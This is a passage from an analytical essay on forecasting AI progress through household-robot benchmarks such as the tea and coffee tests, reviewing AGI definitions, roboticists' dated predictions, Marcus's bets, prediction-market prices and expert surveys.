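The abbreviation HLMI is especially easy to misread because sources define it differently. AI Impacts uses it for machines that can do every task. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it stands for human-level machine intelligence and means being better than people at every *cognitive* task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it for machines that can collectively do more than 90% of the tasks in an American database of occupations better than the median person paid to do them. That database covers manual jobs as well as office work, so the total depends heavily on robots. Still, making tea could be among the tasks left over, or it could be done by a machine that does nothing else, since the definition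 counts the machines collectively.

Definitions built on the word "most" have a similar problem. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that this leaves open which tasks count and what "most" means. If desk work makes up more than half of economically valuable work by value, a system without a body could meet the definition. Morris and colleagues suspected that OpenAI didn't intend to require robots, because it had closed its robotics division in 2021.

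A few researchers have instead defined a threshold specifically for AI systems with bodies. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) defines embodied AGI as systems that interact like people and do diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world at a human level. It sets out five levels of progress toward that goal and places the systems of 2025 between the first and second. The fifth level covers all tasks without human intervention, so a forecast of when AI will reach it can treat passing the tea test as a necessary condition.

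Someone forecasting a desk-work threshold can use a household test if a person does the physical work, as Phil did when Claude directed him around his flat. Getting lost in a corridor and mistaking a saucepan for a kettle are failures of perception and planning, which Hendrycks and colleagues do count. A model that couldn't guide a willing adult to a cup of coffee, given good video and a fair chance to ask questions, would have trouble meeting their definition. A system could fail this test and still meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold, which allows it to fall short on 10% of the non-physical tasks in each job.

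### Would physical work follow quickly?

The tea test might matter indirectly even to a forecaster who cares only about desk work. If AI that automated research would soon produce robots able to make tea, then a reason to doubt that such robots are coming would also be a reason to doubt that research will be automated.

The case for a short delay is that AI could add research effort, some of which could go to robot control. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, reports that participants largely agreed on how AI would take over research. AI tools would first speed up programming, then AI would handle parts of a project under human direction, and eventually it would run complete cycles of research. Nearly all participants were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, as the natural result,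 though they differed widely on when it might happen and how fast.

Much of what holds robots back also seems to be software. People can already cook by operating simple grippers, and in the *VIA* trials better models succeeded far more often with the same arm. Better software might also learn more from each recording and so need less data. And one good robot is enough to pass the tea test, so factories don't have to mass-produce them first.

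The case for a long delay is that a robot's physical experiments are slower than computation. Water takes a few minutes to boil no matter how clever the researcher is, and someone has to build the robot's hands, wear them out and build better ones. Simulation avoids only some of these delays. Holson's comparison of home robots with Waymo's driverless cars also suggests that the rare failures left at the end can take longer to fix than the common ones fixed first.

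Recent progress also suggests some delay between machines doing intellectual work and doing physical work. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to be able to wire a new house slightly before they could prove publishable theorems. Language models have since started doing research mathematics, but no robot appears to have wired a house.

A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that at today's pace a robot able to pass is *T* years away, that a fraction *s* of that time goes on research AI could speed up, and that AI does this research *k* times as fast. If the work happens one stage after another, the new wait is

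*T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

Suppose a household robot is ten years away and research then becomes ten times faster. If research accounts for 80% of the ten years, the robot arrives in 2.8 years. If it accounts for only 40%, the robot takes 6.4 years, and even infinitely fast research couldn't bring that below six. The size of the speed-up therefore matters less than the share of the work that has to happen in the physical world. Optimists can fairly reply that this share isn't fixed, because a better researcher needs fewer experiments. But nobody has measured it for household robots, so confident claims on either side are mostly guesses about this share.

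The same disagreement appears in forecasts about AI in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that large gains on benchmarks may or may not lead to wider effects on society, and identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expects rapid change, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take decades. Delays can occur even in work that doesn't need robots. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it actually does half of them, and says the gap could easily last several years because of regulation and the time needed to fit AI into particular jobs. That kind of delay wouldn't postpone the tea test much, since one laboratory can take a robot to a few dozen houses without waiting for wider adoption.

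A forecaster can also use a belief about the delay to set another ceiling. Suppose the forecaster thinks that if AI reaches a desk-work threshold by 2030, there is an 80% chance that a robot will pass the tea test by 2035. The chance of a pass by 2035 must then be at least 80% of the chance that AI reaches the desk-work threshold by 2030. If the forecaster gives the pass a 40% chance, the chance of reaching the desk-work threshold by 2030 can be at most 40% / 0.8 = 50%.

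People who expect capable robots to follow soon after human-level desk work therefore have the most reason to lower their forecasts when robots improve slowly. Someone who expects a delay of decades can accept that robots keep failing the kitchen test and still forecast human-level desk work next year. For someone who thinks there is only a 30% chance of a pass within those five years, the calculation gives a ceiling of 133%, which doesn't restrict the forecast.

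But a forecaster who expects a short delay shouldn't get the 40% just by extending the trend in robot performance. Such a forecaster expects much of the progress to come in a burst after AI has automated research, which the trend up to 2026 wouldn't show. The estimate for robots has to include the chance of that burst, so it already depends on a forecast of the desk-work threshold.

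## Forecasts tied to household tasks and how they have fared

Forecasters rarely publish the conditional probabilities that these calculations require. Most give a single date or percentage, often for a robot task other than making tea. Roboticists have been publishing such dates the longest, and most have expected a long wait.

### Three roboticists

In March 2014, newspapers reported a prediction by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor working at Google, that robots would outsmart their makers by 2029. Winfield replied on Robohub that he was confident they would not. Besides his points about bodies and upbringing, he argued that faster computers would not be enough, just as plenty of marble is not enough to build a cathedral. He said nobody had a design for a robot as intelligent as a person or knew how to build one. Robots also couldn't apply what they learned to a completely different problem, as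 people do, and no very large research project was tackling all these problems together. One candidate, Robot Companions, had been shortlisted for ten years of European funding but didn't get it.

With about three years to go, his forecast looks fairly likely to hold for robots, though some of his reasons have held up better than others. Money is less scarce now that investors are spending heavily on humanoids. Computing power has mattered a great deal, but he was right that it also needed a design, and the design behind today's language models dates from 2017. His point about learning still applies to robots, which engineers have to train separately for each new chore.

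Winfield's first objection was that nobody had defined "as smart as humans", and he didn't settle on a test himself. If language models do most desk work in 2029 but robots still can't reliably make tea, he and Kurzweil could both claim to have been right.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most of the predictions about robots are that something will not happen before a given year.

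| What the robot does | Not before | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets around almost any American home, in a lab demonstration | 2026 | Nobody has shown it |
| The same, as an expensive product | 2030 | "In real danger" |
| The same, as an affordable product | 2035 | "In real danger" |
| Carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door, in a lab demonstration | 2025 | Nobody has shown it |
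| The same, in regular use | 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| Helps elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| Has dexterous hands that are generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, he hopes) | Very slow progress |
| Seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Still open |

The entry about getting around a home is closest to the tea test, because it includes steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that no home robot had yet coped with a cluttered house and even a single step. He doesn't count small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful once they arrive. He had not changed his mind by July. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks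 (2026) dismissed the homes in humanoid videos as movie sets with wide walkways and nobody in the way. A 2026 review by Epoch AI reports that robots already deliver food in several cities and move goods around warehouses, but still do most household tasks only in the lab. The two accounts are compatible, since a pavement is easier to drive along than a cluttered hallway.

Brooks thinks his predictions have held up pretty well and that, if anything, he was a little too optimistic. His record is good, but "not before" predictions are easy to get right. If he had written 2050 beside every entry, he would have a perfect score so far, but we would have learned less. "In real danger" is also a strange verdict on a prediction that no product will appear before 2030, because the prediction becomes more likely to be right the longer nobody demonstrates one. He seems, though, to have also treated 2030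 and 2035 as rough arrival dates for the products. His original schedule put the expensive product four years after the demonstration. If the demonstration still hadn't happened by July 2026, the same interval would put the product no earlier than the second half of 2030.

A robot could pass the tea test in a ground-floor flat without meeting Brooks's standard, since it might not encounter any steps. It could also pass without refuting his newer prediction that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. People have already cooked meals by operating two-fingered grippers, so a robot may not need humanlike dexterity to make tea.

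Holson has changed his mind the most. He told Scientific American in 2026 that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six. The quick success at his household challenges persuaded him that a robot could do something useful in a human space, at least as a demonstration, much sooner than he had expected. He did not become as optimistic about reliability. If home robots took the same 15 years as Waymo's cars to get from demonstrations to paying customers, they would go on sale around 2040.

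"At least six years" from 2026 means 2032 or later, whereas Brooks, the supposed pessimist, gave 2030 as the earliest date for his expensive product. The products aren't quite the same, and both dates are lower limits, so neither man has said when he expects to buy one.

### Marcus's kitchen

Gary Marcus put cooking into a bet. On 30 May 2022 Elon Musk had said that he expected AGI by 2029, and the next day Marcus answered with an open letter. In Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, the last of the five things is a list of what AI will not be able to do in 2029:

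1. Watch a movie and say accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which Marcus described as extending Wozniak's cup of coffee.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

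Marcus adapted the list from something he and Ernest Davis wrote for a person working with Metaculus, a forecasting site. He offered to bet Musk $100,000, with Musk winning if AI managed at least three of the five tasks. In 2024 Marcus specified that a single system had to do all three. Within a week of the original offer, other people, starting with the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa, had raised the stake to $500,000. A *Fortune* article by Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) changed the wording about the kitchen to "any old random kitchen". Musk hadn't replied by then.

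One reader of Marcus complained that the bet favoured him, because AGI might exist by 2029 and still fail the kitchen task if nobody had built a sufficiently dexterous robot. This is a reasonable objection to the third item but a weaker one to the bet as a whole, since a system with no body could still win by doing three of the four desk tasks. The bet therefore does not test whether cooking is necessary for AGI.

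Marcus's next bet, in December 2024, was with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI could do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists but dropped physical ones, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. Both still agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality.

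Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks if AI falls short, and Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage picks if it succeeds. Someone taking Brundage's side with their own money would need to be at least 91% confident that AI will succeed to expect to break even. Unlike the coffee markets, the bet has judges decide whether each task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so AI can get credit for a task that nobody has attempted.

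### A competent cook by 2030

Matthew Barnett turned Marcus's third item into a question for Metaculus. Barnett, in *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, had to decide what a competent cook is. Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, reproduces his rules. Before 1 January 2030, a robot must:

- cook in at least three kitchens that it didn't see in training
- prepare at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook, each with three or more ingredients and some real preparation
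- fail with no more than 1% of dishes
- take no more than 130% of a professional cook's time
- need no more than a week in each kitchen to learn where things are and how to use them.

The last rule makes this rather different from the tea test, because Barnett's robot can spend days looking through the cupboards, while Hall's has to find the coffee a few minutes after entering the house. Barnett's question is much harder in every other respect. It requires cooking skills, such as frying an onion, that a robot wouldn't need to pass Hall's test.

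It isn't clear whether the twenty dishes are a total or a number for each kitchen, which affects how hard the reliability rule is to meet. A robot that ruins 5% of its dishes has a 36% chance of cooking twenty in a row without a failure, but only a 5% chance of cooking sixty. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 1%, a team would need 299 dishes without a failure.

The forecast has hardly moved. It was 27% in October 2024, and Metaculus had it at 26% that December, with the middle half of forecasters between 12% and 54%. The median on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* was still 26% in July 2025, from 302 forecasters, and again in September. The mean was 33.5%, because some forecasters were much more optimistic than the rest. Traders on Manifold's copy of the question put the chance at 24%, though there were only twelve of them. These figures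 all predate Physical Intelligence's robots doing most of Holson's challenges, so forecasters might well be more optimistic now.

### Coffee on Manifold

Manifold also has several markets on the coffee test itself. One of them, *Will a robot be created...*, is about whether a robot will pass before 2029. Under its rules, the robot must enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen, recognise the equipment and make a proper cup of coffee within 20 minutes. Somebody must also publish a report on the robot's design and performance, and a journal or relevant media outlet must cover it.

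| Robot passes | Date of the price | Traders | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | November 2025 | 18 | 56% |
| Before 2029 | May 2026 | 22 | 73% |
| Before 2030 | April 2025 | 14 | 80% |
| Before 2031 | July 2025 | 23 | 71% |
| Before 2035 | January 2025 | 8 | 92% |

The figure for 2031 comes from Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created*, which gave 38% to the years 2025–2027 and 33% to 2028–2030. The prices seem to imply that a robot is less likely to pass by the end of 2030 than by the end of 2029, which is impossible. They are from different months, so traders could have changed their minds in between, but more likely too few people trade in these markets to keep them consistent. One trader on the 2029 market asked why there was such a big jump between it and the 2030 market.

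The price in Manifold's 2029 market rose from 56% to 73% over half a year, but this may not reflect progress during that time, because only four more people had joined and only about 400 units of play money had changed hands. The comments give some idea of traders' reasons. One trader bought shares after a company launched a home robot and predicted success in 2026, but according to a critical follow-up comment, the company was really gathering training data in its first customers' homes.

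The market's rules are also much easier to satisfy than those of a proper trial, because they require only one documented success and don't limit the number of attempts. If a robot can make coffee in only one home out of five and its makers try ten homes, there is an 89% chance that it will succeed in at least one, which they can then document. The rules require the robot to navigate autonomously, but they don't explicitly forbid a person from controlling its arms once it reaches the kitchen. A careful judge would presumably refuse to count that, since the introduction describes the test as one for autonomous robots.

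Forecasts for kitchen robots depend partly on how reliable the robot must be. Manifold traders gave a robot an 80% chance of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen before 2030, while Metaculus forecasters gave one only a 26% chance of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen by the same deadline. One success is enough for the coffee question, but the cooking question requires a robot that hardly ever fails.

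### Whether a person could pass

Manifold's parody market *Will a human be created...* shows how much the publication rules matter. It copies the criteria almost word for word but replaces the robot with a human and sets the deadline at 2040. It states that no human has yet demonstrated the ability. Traders put the chance at 73% in April 2025, and Manifold showed 76% by July.

Nearly everyone who read the question could have passed the test themselves, but they doubted whether anyone would write it up. One trader bought YES shares thinking that the market was about robots, then noticed the word "human" and switched to NO because of the rule about journals and media outlets. Another pointed out that people often make coffee in rented holiday homes. Someone asked whether a burglar would count if the local news reported that he had made coffee. The market's creator said yes, although it would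 be difficult to get a public report that included the time taken. Security camera footage would be enough.

At the time, the equivalent market for robots stood at 91%. Taken literally, the prices meant that traders thought a robot was more likely than a human to pass the coffee test by 2040. Some traders were obviously joking, but the bet is sensible because a robot company has every incentive to time, document and publicize a successful test, while nobody does this for a guest who makes coffee in someone else's kitchen.

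The price of such a market reflects both the chance that somebody can pass and the chance that a pass gets recorded in the required way. For people the first is practically 100%, so the parody's 73% is an estimate of the second. If robots were no more likely than people to have their coffee-making documented, the robot market couldn't sensibly be above 73% either. Forecasters interested in ability have to correct for the chance that a pass goes unrecorded, and would do better with rules like Marcus and Brundage's, which are based on what is feasible.

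One commenter on the parody points out that a well-designed experiment would use humans as a control. A team that ran such an experiment and published its results could settle both markets in one afternoon.

### General AI and a model car

Metaculus has two much larger questions about general AI, and only the second includes any physical work.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | An easier version of the Turing test | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to unmask the machine |
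| Knowledge and reasoning | Ambiguous sentences that need common sense, and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam | At least 75% in every subject of a wide exam, and 90% on average |
| Other tasks | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Physical task | None | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |
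| Median, early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 |
| Median, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The car is a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or equivalent. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria, requires only "appropriate actuators" and a single success. Building the model tests fine handling much more than making tea does, but it doesn't test what Hall most wanted to test, because the parts and instructions all come in one box, which the robot doesn't have to find.

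The medians in July 2026 were a little over four years apart, but the questions differ in too many ways for that gap to show how long forecasters expect robotics to lag behind. The question with the robotics task also has a longer and more hostile conversation test, in which the machine has to handle pictures and sound. Its exam sets a minimum score for every subject, and it adds programming problems. Both questions exclude systems cobbled together from specialised parts, but judges could apply that rule more strictly to one list of tasks than to the other.

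Adding requirements can also make the forecast date later, even if none of them is especially hard. Suppose the conversation test and the car task each have a 50% chance of being completed by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that both are completed by then is only 25%, so the median date for the pair is later than 2030, even though the median for each task is 2030. To learn how much of the delay comes from the car task, Metaculus would have to ask the same people the same question with and without it.

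Both medians have also moved further away. In March 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026. By July 2026, it was August 2028. The median for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), moved 30 months later over a period of 17 months. Forecasters therefore expected a longer wait in July 2026 than in early 2025, although language models had improved greatly in between. This may be because they had come to doubt that anyone would run these particular tests, as some forecasters did in the 2022 tournament.

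A more basic objection is that neither list requires generality. One critic points out that a developer could train an existing language model further on each of the four tasks for weakly general AI. The result would be a single network, so it would meet the rule against cobbling parts together, yet it might be no better than before at anything else. The critic thinks the same applies to the harder list, since building a model car or answering multiple-choice questions doesn't require a system to cope with unfamiliar tasks. A defender replies that the tasks were chosen to be so different that any one system able to do them all would have to be general.

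The critic seems right that the rules don't forbid training a system for the tasks, just as Hall's rules don't stop a company from practising in 5,000 other homes. The defender's best point is that nobody appears to have built such a system to meet the question's criteria. But a company that wanted to announce the first "general AI" would have a motive to try, and forecasters have to guess how the judges would respond.

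### What the surveys expected

Since at least 2016, AI researchers have forecast when machines will be able to do household tasks. In a survey that year, which AI Impacts helped to run, the median forecasts were about 2022 for a robot that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker, and about 2060 for machines that could routinely prove publishable theorems. Ten years later, language models do research mathematics, while robots that do laundry commercially still need people to step in. The researchers were too optimistic about laundry and far too pessimistic about theorems, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

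Their dates for machines that can do every task have moved closer. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance by about 2061, and those in the survey that Grace and colleagues reported gave the same chance by 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines these answers with the much later ones about automating every occupation, and recommends giving two points instead of a single median. On this reading, the researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and likely (80%) to be feasible by 2103. This 55-year range shows how little they agree much better than a single date would.

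The Forecasting Research Institute asks its experts about a threshold for AGI that excludes jobs that are mostly physical. Their median estimate of the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists was 80%. Assuming that happens, their median date for AGI is 2050. The typical expert therefore gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%, though medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

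Gunz writes that experts surveyed about the coffee test gave a median prediction of 2034 for a robot that makes coffee in three unfamiliar places without any mistakes. He doesn't say which experts or how many, so the number deserves little weight. Three flawless visits could plausibly come several years after the single success that Manifold's traders are betting on.

### A ceiling from the cooking forecast

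The most usable of these probabilities is the 26% for a competent cook before 2030, since it comes from a few hundred forecasters and the question has fairly strict rules. Cooks are paid workers, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people must be able to cook. The chance that such machines exist before 2030 therefore can't exceed 26% plus the chance that they exist but nobody has demonstrated the cooking. A forecaster who accepts the 26% and puts the second chance at 4% can give such machines at most a 30% chance of existing before 2030.

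The researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave machines that can do every job in the economy a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between the two gives about 16% by 2030, well below the 26% ceiling. Suppose someone says 50% by 2030 but also accepts the 26% forecast for a demonstration of a machine cooking twenty dishes. They must then put at least 24% on futures in which machines can do every job and nobody has shown one cooking those dishes. They would need to explain why such machines exist in almost a third of all the futures without a demonstration.

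The same ceiling doesn't apply to Metaculus's general AI, which has to build a model car but not cook. In February 2025 the median forecast for its arrival was April 2030, so forecasters gave it almost a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, about twice the chance they gave on the cooking question. Anyone who held both views would have to see a more than 20% chance of general AI arriving before 2030 with no competent robot cook on record. Different groups answered the two questions, about 1,500 people for general AI and 300 for cooking, which may explain some of the difference.
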